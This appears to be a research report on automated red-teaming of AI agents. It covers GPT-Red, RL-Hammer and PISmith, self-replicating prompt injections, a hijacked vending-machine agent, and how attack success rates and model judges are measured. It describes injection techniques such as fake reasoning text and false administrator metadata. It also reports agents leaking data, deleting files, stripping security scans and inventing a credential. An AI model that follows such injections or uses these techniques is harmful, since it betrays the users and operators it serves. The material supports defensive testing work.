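Automated red-teamers had tended to repeat known attacks or produce new ones that didn't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), OpenAI trained attacker models in an attempt to get attacks that were both varied and successful. OpenAI then announced an attacker trained against its browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The attacker could try an injection in a simulator and see how the agent would behave, CyberScoop reported.

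GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that they started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production GPT-5 model. Each pass through the training loop has seven steps.

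1. **Environment.** The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender to carry it out.
2. **Insertion point and goal.** It chooses where the attack will go, usually the result of a tool call, and what the attack should achieve, such as sending an API key to an outside address. It also gives GPT-Red some limited knowledge, such as the user's latest message.
3. **Trial queries.** GPT-Red saves a draft attack in a file and calls a tool that runs the defender on it. The tool returns the defender's trajectory and comments from judge models, and GPT-Red revises the draft.
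4. **Final submission.** When GPT-Red is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one attack. The trial runs don't count towards the reward.
5. **Validity check.** Programs and language models check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack gets zero.
6. **Resumed run.** The program inserts the attack at the chosen point, and the defender continues its task from there.
7. **Rewards and updates.** The program scores both sides and updates both models.

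The trial queries teach GPT-Red how to investigate a defender as well as what to write. It has a terminal, so it can write a program that tests many variants of an attack at once. In one example, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

Wallace and colleagues tested the value of trial queries separately, using an attacker model without this training. They compared revising a single attack through successive queries with making the same number of independent attempts. Revision succeeded in a larger share of test cases, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

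GPT-Red often receives more information than a real attacker would. The query tool can report the probability that the defender gave to each piece of text it produced. GPT-Red can therefore learn from a failed attack if it made the harmful tool call more probable. The supplier in the office example would see, at most, whether the string arrived.

### What GPT-Red may edit

An attacker model rewarded only for reaching its goal would learn to use access that a real attacker wouldn't have. For instance, the easiest way to get the payroll out of the office is to rewrite the assistant's configuration, which no supplier can do. GPT-Red is therefore allowed to change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. It can replace one search result, but it can't change how the search tool works or edit AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. Some environments also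 limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the tool's normal output.

AutoRedClaw, which generates attacks on OpenClaw, states similar rules in its prompt. GPT-Red's rules also affect its reward, so training discourages invalid attacks. Wallace and colleagues say the checks are highly effective, but they base this on inspecting examples and give no error rate.

The checks also can't correct a faulty scoring program. In one exercise, the system prompt banned emojis and symbols, and a program scanned replies for violations. The attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted that reply as a violation. The attack was valid and met the program's definition of success, but the defender had done nothing unsafe. Wallace and colleagues call such tricks common, so a high success rate in training may partly reflect ambiguous rules.

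These limits fit an outsider who controls one document, and some of the environments fit a hostile user, but they don't fit a malicious skill author. Wallace and colleagues list no environment in which GPT-Red edits a skill, and a skill file is closer to AGENTS.md than to a search result. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about poisoned skills like those SkillJect produces.

### Converting ordinary tasks

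Training on this scale needs far more test cases than people could write by hand. OpenAI already had many tasks for teaching its models to browse, write code and use tools, each with a way to check the result, and it turned these into attack scenarios.

For the office assistant, the conversion would start from an ordinary invoice task. The training program lets the assistant work until it opens the supplier's PDF, pauses the run, has the attacker model fill in the remarks field, and then resumes the run. The task's existing check provides *U*, so the designer only has to add a check for *G*.

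Wallace and colleagues converted tasks involving websites, connected services such as Gmail, developer-defined functions, and code. In some environments, the attack has to be an image, such as a web page banner or a scanned receipt. If the attacker replaces an image the user needs, the new image must keep the facts required for the task so that the defender can still finish it.

Direct injections have a separate set of environments. A system or developer message sets a rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker model writes a lower-authority message meant to make the defender break that rule. These environments test one form of privilege escalation, in which low-authority text overrides high-authority text. GPT-Red also trained to make models produce forbidden content, which has little to do with an agent's permissions.

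A converted environment keeps the assumptions of the original task. If every invoice task runs under an account with access to the whole drive, the attacker model will learn to exploit that access and get little practice against a well-restricted assistant. The benefit of conversion is that OpenAI can also convert the tasks it adds for a new tool.

### Why one defender made the attacks repetitive

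In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker model often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which researchers call mode collapse. This happens because the reward depends only on success. Once the attacker has an attack that works nine times out of ten, an unfamiliar one will usually score lower, and each update makes the familiar attack more likely.

Repeating the same attack earns less reward when there are many defenders. Suppose there are nine, each with a different weakness, and the training program picks one at random each round. An attack that works on only one of them succeeds in a ninth of the rounds. To do better, the attacker model has to use its trial queries to find out which weakness the defender has, then choose an attack that exploits it.

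Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many attacks didn't carry over, as one would expect if the attacker had tailored them to each defender rather than relying on a single trick that worked on nearly all of them.

Training against a defender that keeps learning makes the attacker vary its attacks over time. In a smaller experiment with direct injections, the attacker's success rate rose as it found a new approach and dipped as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker began with crude attempts to override the system message and later used "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender mistakes the attacker's instruction for something it has already decided to do. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn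 were good at breaking that defender but worse against others, and more likely to repeat themselves. Wallace and colleagues mention this comparison but don't publish its results.

The experiment with nine defenders doesn't show that self-play is needed for varied attacks, because those defenders were frozen. The paper is unclear about how much of GPT-Red's training was self-play. Its abstract describes defenders training alongside the attacker, but its account of the final run describes a suite of past models up to GPT-5.5. The team bases its claim that the finished GPT-Red writes diverse attacks on its reading of examples.

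### Stealing data from a coding agent

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on ten data-exfiltration scenarios that it hadn't seen in training. The target was Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. For comparison, OpenAI prompted GPT-5.5, which had no attacker training, to do the same task. The harness let both attackers choose which scenario to attack next and apply lessons from one scenario to another. Each attacker made three independent runs.

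GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress. GPT-Red also used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) relative to what it achieved, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper.

This comparison is the cleanest evidence for what training added, because GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5 and the two attackers differ mainly in the extra training. But the test is small. With ten scenarios, solving one more raises an attacker's score by ten percentage points, and three runs give only a rough idea of the variation. OpenAI also wrote the scenarios and chose a small model as the target. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but its training included coding tasks in general.

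### Changing prices on a vending machine

The vending-machine test is an example of privilege escalation. An AI agent called Vendy, built by the company Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. OpenAI gave GPT-Red three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the $0.50 minimum, get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

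GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation that closely matched it. It tried many messages in the simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals. The attack relied on false metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

This is a direct injection because it arrived as a customer's message. It combines two of the three meanings of privilege escalation. The agent treated a customer's text as if it had an administrator's authority, then acted as a confused deputy by setting prices on the customer's behalf, although nobody's permissions changed.

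The weakness is that the system relies on a message's text to identify its sender. If the harness took the sender's identity from Slack's records and allowed only administrators to change prices, a false claim in the message would have no effect, however convincing.

The test shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a live agent, but not how often, because there was only one agent and Wallace and colleagues report no success rate. They also don't say whether an untrained GPT-5.5 could have done the same. It may well have been able to, since a false claim of authority is an old trick. An ordinary customer wouldn't have the accurate simulation, but could practise on the real agent at the risk of being noticed. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

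### Injections that copy themselves

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, a post about an attack that makes an agent pass it on. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report that quotes the post at length, OpenAI had required GPT-Red's injections to meet its usual goals and also get the target to repeat the injection somewhere others could read it.

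The attacker model found prompt injections that make an agent copy them into its output in June, during the adversarial training of GPT-5.6. In the simplest case, an agent answered an email and included the attack in its reply. In others, the agent copied the attack into a file or a code comment after doing damage, such as deleting a folder of reports or removing a security scan from a build script. Cross (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the tool calls were all simulated and that each example shows one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents passing it on.

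Whether such an injection would spread depends on more than one agent's behaviour. Suppose each affected agent sends the text to *n* recipients, a share *a* of them have agents that read it, and each of those agents copies it with probability *p*. On average the number of affected agents grows only if

*n* × *a* × *p* > 1.

With 20 recipients, 30% of whom use such agents, and a 10% chance of copying, the product is 0.6, so the attack dies out. OpenAI's examples show that *p* can be above zero in simulation but don't estimate it for real deployments. The company knows of no real incident.

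Not every example required a specially trained attacker. A GPT-Red-style attacker based on GPT-5.4 mini found the email and file attacks, but CBINEWS reports that GPT-5.5 running in Codex found a longer attack that led an agent through a series of Slack messages.

### Smaller attackers that outsiders can train

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company and separate from the models it releases, so that attackers can't use it. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the Codex or vending-machine tests, or check OpenAI's claim that GPT-Red outperformed human red-teamers. They can train smaller attacker models with two published methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith.

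Wen and colleagues introduced RL-Hammer in 2025. It trains the attacker against two models at once, a well-defended target and an easier one. Against the defended target alone, nearly every early attack would fail and the attacker would learn nothing. The easier target lets some attacks succeed from the start. *Learning to Inject* (2026) classifies RL-Hammer as a transfer attack because the attacker learns on one set of tasks and then attacks others.

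In an example from *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a user asks an agent to open a recipe page containing text that requests a $500 transfer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, ignored the transfer request as first worded. After 20 passes through RL-Hammer's training data, the attacker model had learned to add assurances that the transfer was already authorized, and Llama complied. A version of Llama with extra training against injections still ignored the reworded request.

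*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses only one target and deals with rare successes by changing the algorithm. Yin, Geng and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO fails against a strong defence in two ways. The attacker copies the few prompts that happened to work, so it settles on one type of attack before finding a good one. Even when it keeps exploring, the many failures outweigh the rare successes.

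An attacker that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. PISmith generates 15 attacks per case. If each has a 1% chance of success, the probability that all 15 fail is 0.99¹⁵, or 86%, and the group then provides no training signal. If one succeeds, its advantage is +3.74, while the 14 failures get −0.27 each, for a total of −3.74. The update therefore pushes the attacker away from the failures as strongly as towards the success, although a failed prompt reveals little about what would work.

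PISmith multiplies the advantage of each success by

γ = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − *r̄*) / 0.5

whenever fewer than half the attacks in the group succeed. With one success in 15, γ is about 4.5, so the success counts for almost 17 instead of 3.74. As successes become common, γ falls to 1 and the algorithm returns to normal.

PISmith also rewards variety to prevent collapse. It measures the attacker's entropy, which is how varied the model's possible outputs are. When entropy falls below a set level, PISmith adds a bonus for raising it, and the bonus is larger when successes are rarer. There is no bonus above that level because too much randomness would produce gibberish.

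Yin and colleagues removed each part in turn, then both, and attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta trained to resist injections. The full method succeeded in 87% of attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks. The average fell to 57% without the extra weight on successes, 9% without the entropy bonus, and 5% without either. The entropy bonus, which prevents collapse, was therefore the more important part. GPT-Red's developers also encountered collapse with a single defender and solved it by adding more defenders, which is expensive for a university group.

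The three attackers differ most in whether they use the target's responses after training. GPT-Red queries its target and revises its attack. RL-Hammer and PISmith write an attack without seeing how the target responds, so any information they use about the target must already be in their weights.

| | GPT-Red | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
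| Targets in training | Many defenders | One defended model and one easier model | One defended model |
| Access to the target | Trial queries with trajectories, and often token probabilities | Outputs | Outputs |
| Attacker's reward | Valid attack that reaches its goal | Success against both targets | 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | No | Yes | Yes |

Both small attackers did very well on InjecAgent, a benchmark that tests whether an agent takes a single harmful step. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. The search methods, which include PAIR and TAP, refine a separate attack for each case. Yin and colleagues tried three of them, and the table shows the best.

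| Target model | Best search method | Ordinary GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 4% | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 46% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 65% | 61% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-5 nano | 18% | 11% | 86% | 95% |

PISmith's large advantage over RL-Hammer comes from the 13 other benchmarks, where it scores 87% to RL-Hammer's 48%. Those benchmarks involve answering questions and summarising documents, and the attacks try to insert phishing links, advertisements or false error messages. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that leak data or exceed their authority.

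The instructions to PISmith's attacker also contain a strategy, which for the 13 benchmarks and InjecAgent is to present the attacker's goal as a newly required step in the user's task. Training then improved on this human-supplied idea. The RL-Hammer attacker in the comparison received the same instructions, so the strategy doesn't explain the difference between the two attackers, but it helps explain why such a small model did so well.

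AgentDojo is harder because the agent has to choose the right tool and fill in the right details. PISmith succeeded in 62% of attempts against GPT-4o mini, 64% against GPT-4.1 nano and 24% against GPT-5 nano. The best of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in 23%, 20% and 2%. Adding training tasks from a second benchmark raised PISmith's success rate against GPT-5 nano to 52%, so the attacker's narrow training partly explains the original figure. All three targets are small models and older than the ones GPT-Red attacked.

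Whether training is cheaper than searching depends on how many cases the tester has. For the 13 benchmarks, PISmith used 100 cases × 10 passes × 15 attacks = 15,000 queries in training, then 10 queries for each of 1,700 test cases, or 32,000 in all. RL-Hammer needed about 47,000 because it trains against two targets. PAIR needs no training but averages 43.8 queries per case, which comes to 74,460. PISmith breaks even with PAIR when

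15,000 + 10*n* = 43.8*n*,

or at about 444 cases. A company with twenty tests for one office assistant would use fewer queries with PAIR, though its attacks would probably be weaker. The count also leaves out the computing power needed to train the attacker.

These comparisons depend heavily on the training budget. Yin and colleagues gave RL-Hammer the same starting model and training cases as PISmith. RL-Hammer's published settings call for 20 passes with 32 attacks per case, and *Heads of Security* (2026) used 310 cases to retrain it against newer models. Together, these give 198,400 attacks, about 13 times as many as PISmith used for the 13 benchmarks. Yin and colleagues therefore show that PISmith learns more from a small budget, but not that it would still perform better if both trained for longer.

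*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, independently retrained both attackers on their published schedules and tested them in AgentDojo against GPT-4o mini with various defences. Both did better against nearly every defence than after a shorter training run, and PISmith improved substantially. AutoDojo's own attacks were still the strongest against eight of the defences, so a defence that withstands a reinforcement-learning attacker may be vulnerable to other attacks.

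## Deciding whether an attack succeeded and how often

SkillAttack, SkillJect and PISmith each report an attack success rate, but they define success differently and allow the attacker different numbers of attempts. Readers need to know these details before comparing the rates.

### What counts as a success

An attack can get partway. In the office exfiltration test, the assistant might say it will send the payroll file and then not send it, or try to open the file and get an error. A tester who records each stage separately can apply a stricter or looser definition of success later.

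| Stage | Evidence in the office tests | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| States an intention | The assistant writes that it will send the payroll | The text influenced the model, but nothing has happened yet |
| Attempts a call | The trajectory contains a request to open or send the payroll | The model didn't resist, though another safeguard may have |
| Reads the secret | The random string appears in a tool's result | Private data is now in the context |
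| Sends the secret out | The random string appears in the fake web service's log | The exfiltration is complete |
| Changes a permission | An account has rights after the run that it lacked before | Someone's powers have grown, even if no data has left |

SkillAttack (Duan et al.) counts an attempted operation as a success, and SkillJect counts a run in which the agent executes the added script. Both criteria measure the model's behavior, so the model has failed even if a firewall blocks the agent's request. A developer choosing between models should know about such failures, but a company that wants to know whether its payroll data is safe needs the rate of completed leaks.

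The stage at which an attack counts as successful can change which model ranks as more vulnerable. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested indirect injections against 19 models that worked through a command line, and scored every run twice. A program checked for concrete results, such as a changed credential file. A model judge read the trajectory and counted the agent as compromised if it acted on the injection even partially. The small open model Llama 3.2 3B was far more vulnerable than GPT-5.4 by the judge's count (29.9% of runs against 12.6%), but slightly less vulnerable by the program's (16.2% against 19.6%). The small model probably often started on the attacker's goal but lacked the skill to finish.

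### Programs and model judges

A program that searches for a planted secret gives the same verdict every time, and it won't count an invented result as a success. In SkillAttack's credential case, the agent once claimed to have found a credential without opening any file. A search for a planted random string would have exposed the invention, because an agent can make up a plausible credential but can't guess the string.

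A program finds only what its designer anticipated. In INFUSE, the program and the judge disagreed on 10.8% of runs. The judge alone reported a compromise in 3,367 runs, and the program alone in 1,022. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 50 of these disagreements by hand. When only the judge reported a compromise, the agent had usually begun to follow the injection but had not produced the result the program checked for. The program's lone reports usually came from something the agent would have done anyway, such as writing a file, that matched the program's pattern. A check in the office test would make the same mistake if it flagged every web request, because the assistant has to make one to get the exchange rate.

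It makes sense to let a program decide the clear cases and a model decide the rest. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate Android apps, uses a program to check the phone's final state and sends only ambiguous runs to a judge model. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses a judge model for most of its tests but scores pop-up attacks by whether the agent's click landed inside the pop-up.

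### How often judges are wrong

To validate a judge, people label a sample of runs without seeing its verdicts. Raw agreement can mislead when most attacks fail. If 90% of attacks fail, a judge that always answers "failed" agrees with people 90% of the time and detects nothing. Researchers therefore also report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The useless judge scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

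INFUSE validates its judges unusually thoroughly. Three people labelled 219 trajectories, with at least two labels for each, and agreed well (κ = 0.85). GPT-4o mini, which judged the benchmark's main results, agreed much less with the human labels (κ = 0.53). It missed 24 of the 60 runs in which people thought the agent had complied, and its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the other runs. A majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human labels almost perfectly (κ = 0.92).

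That comparison is somewhat unfair to the single judge, because Nguyen and colleagues chose 100 of the 219 runs from those on which the three judges had disagreed. It also doesn't show that INFUSE's main success rates are too low. On a larger sample of 2,996 runs, GPT-4o mini reported a compromise in 19.5%, more than the 17.6% from the majority vote. Some of GPT-4o mini's errors are noise, since it gave the same verdict on only 90.2% of 388 trajectories when it judged them a second time.

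Other validations look better.

- *SynChain* (2026), which tests attacks on computer-use agents, checked 100 execution traces against human verdicts. Its judge agreed on 96 (κ = 0.91), and all four errors were false alarms.
- In *MobileWorldSafety*, an expert agreed with the judge on 70 of 76 ambiguous runs. Most of the disagreements concerned whether the agent had read the injected content before it stopped.
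- Yin and colleagues checked 200 responses to PISmith's attacks, and the judge matched two human annotators on 196. In the other four, it had accepted partial or ambiguous compliance as success.

GPT-4o mini did poorly as a judge in INFUSE but better in PISmith, probably because of what it had to read. An injected error message in a short answer is easier to recognise than one harmful command in a long series of shell commands. INFUSE's sample also contained more hard cases. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge validated on chatbot replies will work on agent trajectories.

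Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *BAITBENCH* (2026) studies agents that take forbidden shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, a different failure that also requires a judge to interpret a long run. People labeled a set of cases selected for their difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 23 of these cases, and people disagreed with that verdict in five of them.

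Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of judge errors. If the true success rate is α, the judge detects a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, then the expected measured rate is

E[ASR] = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

INFUSE's single judge detects 60% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones, which makes weak and strong agents look more alike than they are. With these rates, a true attack success rate of 50% would appear as 35%, and a true rate of 2% would appear as 11%, mostly from false alarms. At a true rate of 20%, the missed attacks and false alarms would cancel out.

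A judge's errors can also differ between the systems being compared. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. SkillAttack's judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the ten target models. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini was 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards models from its own family, which is small compared with the differences between most models. Duan and colleagues didn't compare their judge with human labels, and they acknowledge that using several judges or human annotation would make the results more reliable.

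### Success per attempt and per test case

Suppose a tester has *n* test cases and makes *k* attempts on each. Let *X*ᵢⱼ = 1 if attempt *j* on case *i* succeeds, and 0 otherwise. Then

ASR per attempt = (1/*nk*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ,

ASR per test case = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *X*ᵢⱼ.

The second formula counts a test case as a success if any of its attempts worked. For example, a tester tries five attacks on each of ten invoices, and ten of the 50 attempts leak the payroll. The ASR per attempt is 20%. The ASR per test case is 20% if all ten leaks came from two invoices, and 100% if each invoice produced one.

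Which rate matters depends on how many tries the attacker gets. A supplier who sends one invoice to each of a thousand companies gets one try at each, so the rate per attempt predicts how many companies will leak data. A clerk who can message the assistant all day needs only one success, so the rate per test case is more relevant, with *k* set to the number of tries the clerk could make before somebody noticed.

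When a search stops at its first success, the success rate is reliable per test case but not per attempt. Easy cases end after one or two attempts while hard ones use the whole budget, so dividing total successes by total attempts understates the average chance of success. A single success also doesn't show whether the prompt works consistently or succeeded by chance. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes rerunning each attack *m* times, each time from a fresh conversation, and reporting a success rate for each attack. A company could use these rates to decide which attacks to keep for later tests.

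If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all *k* fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* = 0.02 on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* = 25 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40.

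### Twenty-five tries against one

In SkillAttack's comparison on popular ClawHub skills, the baseline of one malicious prompt succeeded on 2% of skills, while SkillAttack succeeded on about 16% with up to 25 runs. If each attempt with the baseline prompt had an independent 2% chance of success on every skill, 25 attempts would have succeeded on about 40% of skills, well above SkillAttack's rate.

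The 40% is only an illustration, because skills aren't equally easy to attack. If the malicious prompt always works on two of the 100 skills and never on the rest, repeating it would still give 2%. If it instead has a 20% chance on each of ten skills and none on the other 90, 25 tries would succeed on about 10% of the skills. For a given average success rate, differences between skills can only lower the result, so 40% is the upper limit and 2% the lower one.

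Attempts on the same skill may also be correlated, because a model that refuses a prompt once will often refuse it again for the same reason. SkillAttack's attempts are dependent by design, since the attacker model writes each new prompt in response to the last failure. The maximum is 25 runs per skill, but the job-listing skill allowed only 15 because the audit found only three attack surfaces in it.

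To find out what refinement adds, a tester would have to give the baseline as many attempts as SkillAttack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues did this for chatbots. They sent 160 supposedly prohibited requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, without a jailbreak, and collected 50 responses to each with the model's randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests succeeded on 88%, but that study used a different judge. Some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, broke no plausible rule, so answering them was hardly a security failure.

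More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly reports success in just 0.7% of harmless runs, and the errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 25 runs for

1 − 0.993²⁵ ≈ 16%

of skills, which matches SkillAttack's average on ClawHub. False alarms probably don't explain most of that result. At a steady error rate they would be spread fairly evenly over the five rounds, while about 70% of the ClawHub successes first came in rounds three and four. But the calculation shows how accurate a judge has to be when one positive verdict ends the search. A second check on every reported success would be cheap, because there are few of them.

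### What repeated attempts did in practice

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-INJECT*, used the benchmark's obvious injections to measure the effect of repeated attempts. In one experiment, they placed each injection at five different lines of the skill file and counted it as successful if the agent carried it out at least once. In another, they varied the skill, the line and the user's task together. The last column below applies the formula for five independent attempts to the single-run rate.

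| Model | Single run, 82 injections | Best of 5 lines, 36 injections | Best of 5, everything varied, 36 injections | Formula, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% | 72.2% | 94% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% | 27.8% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 16.7% | 58% |
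| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 19.4% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% | 50.0% | 94% |

According to the paper, the columns should not be compared directly, because the experiments used different subsets of injections and different judges. Still, all 16 best-of-five results are below the formula's values, most of them far below, and for Opus 4.5, five tries instead of one made almost no difference. This is most likely because each model nearly always carries out some injections and nearly always rejects others.

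Schmotz and colleagues conclude that the injection's position in the file matters most and the user's task matters little. The evidence for position is weaker than it looks, because trying an injection at five different lines also means running the agent five times. They don't report a control that repeats the run with the injection in the same place, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from chance.

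The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern in an earlier test, which used AgentDojo to attack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported that the average success rate across five attacker goals rose from 57% to 80% when each attack was tried 25 times instead of once. If the attempts had been independent and the goals equally difficult, the formula would have given almost 100%.

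The model is long out of date, but CAISI's advice to report each goal separately still applies. The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. An average gives them equal weight, although stealing the files once would matter far more than sending many harmless emails. For the office assistant, the payroll and the exchange-rate request should have separate rows for the same reason.

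### The user's task belongs beside the attack

An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent that does nothing will never leak data. Evaluations should report that share both with and without an attack. The share without an attack shows whether the agent is useful at all, and the drop under attack shows how much the attack disrupts the agent's ordinary work, even when it misses its goal.

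Four models from INFUSE illustrate this. The model judge scored all three columns.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Task completed, no attack | Task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

GPT-5-Nano and Haiku 4.5 have the same attack success rate, but Haiku 4.5 completed far fewer tasks when an injection was present. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of runs on any model, so most of the tasks it didn't complete failed in some other way. GPT-5 often carried out the injection alongside the user's task, as if it were another required step, so a user who saw only the finished work would have little reason to suspect an attack.

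Sonnet 4.6 appears to be the safest of the four, but a spending limit cut many of its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating its 3.2% as evidence of robustness. The no-attack column is also less precise than the others because it uses only one run of each of 40 tasks, so a single task can change a result by 2.5 points.

Averages can still hide how often the attack and the user's task both succeed, which is the worst combination. A tester should therefore record both outcomes for each run and count the four possible combinations. Some attacks make the task impossible, for example by encrypting the files it needs. Skill-Inject excludes these task-attack pairs from its task completion rate, because counting them would make the agent look incompetent for failures the attack caused.

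### The missing class for privilege escalation

Skill-Inject and SkillAttack share eight harm classes, which include data exfiltration but not privilege escalation, though both papers mention escalation when explaining why skills are dangerous. Exfiltration is the largest class in Skill-Inject, with 26 of the 76 entries in its category table.

A judge would still record some escalations under another class. If the invoice skill added an outsider to the administrators' group, a judge could call that a backdoor. If the assistant told a clerk someone's salary, a judge might call it exfiltration. But if it opened the payroll and left the figures out of its reply, none of the eight classes would clearly apply. So a low overall ASR from either project is little evidence that an agent stays within its authority.

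INFUSE does have a separate class, which contains 12 of its 56 attacks. The published examples include opening a project folder to every account, promoting a service account from viewer to administrator, and adding an attacker's login key. A program can check whether each of these succeeded by inspecting the state of the system. But they all involve changes to permissions or accounts, and INFUSE excludes hostile users, so it can't test whether a clerk without access to the payroll can get it through the assistant.

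Each of the three meanings of privilege escalation needs its own observable outcome and its own control. For the office assistant, the outcomes and controls could be as follows.

| Meaning | Outcome that counts as a success | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Low-authority text treated as an instruction | The assistant takes a marked action that only the supplier's text requests, such as writing an invented code in the ledger | The same invoice with neutral text in the remarks field, after which the code should not appear |
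| Confused deputy | The access log shows that the assistant opened the payroll while serving the clerk, who may not open it | The payroll manager asks the same question and gets the answer |
| Changed permissions | An account or token has a right after the run that it lacked before and that nobody authorised | The same task without the attack leaves all rights unchanged |

For text with borrowed authority, the invented code serves the same purpose as the random string in the payroll. The assistant could have learned the code only from the supplier, so its presence in the ledger links the action to the supplier's text. If several agents work together, the tester should also log the authority label on each message, to catch a harness that raises the label as messages pass between agents.

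To detect a confused deputy, the program checks every line of the access log against the condition given earlier, that (clerk, payroll) ∉ *R* but (assistant, payroll) ∈ *R*.

For changed permissions, let *P*₀ be the set of rights before the run, *P*₁ the set afterwards, and *A* the new rights that the task authorises. The attack succeeds if

*P*₁ \ (*P*₀ ∪ *A*) ≠ ∅.

Comparing snapshots of permissions from before and after the run misses any right that the assistant gains, uses and gives up in between, so the tester also needs a log of permission changes. A short program can then try to use each new right, for instance by opening a file that the account previously couldn't open.

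## Automated testing compared with human red-teamers

GPT-Red and PISmith start with a goal, a place to put the attack and a test of success that someone else has chosen. A human red-teamer often has to find these first. Most studies comparing human and automated red-teamers give both the same scenarios, so they measure which is better at writing attack prompts, which is only part of a red-teamer's job.

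### How a manual assessment proceeds

Before a manual test of the office assistant, the tester and the company agree on which accounts and systems the test may touch, whether the tester may pose as a supplier as well as a clerk, and whom to call if real payroll data turns up. This scope also limits what they can conclude from the results. If the company rules out changes to the invoice skill, for instance, the test will provide no evidence about a malicious skill author.

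The tester then explores the system without attacking it. Acting as the clerk, they give the assistant ordinary work, ask which folders it can open, and upload a damaged invoice to see what happens. They also read the invoice skill. Suppose the error message for the damaged invoice includes the full path to a folder on the shared drive, and the exchange-rate request repeats the currency field exactly as the supplier typed it.

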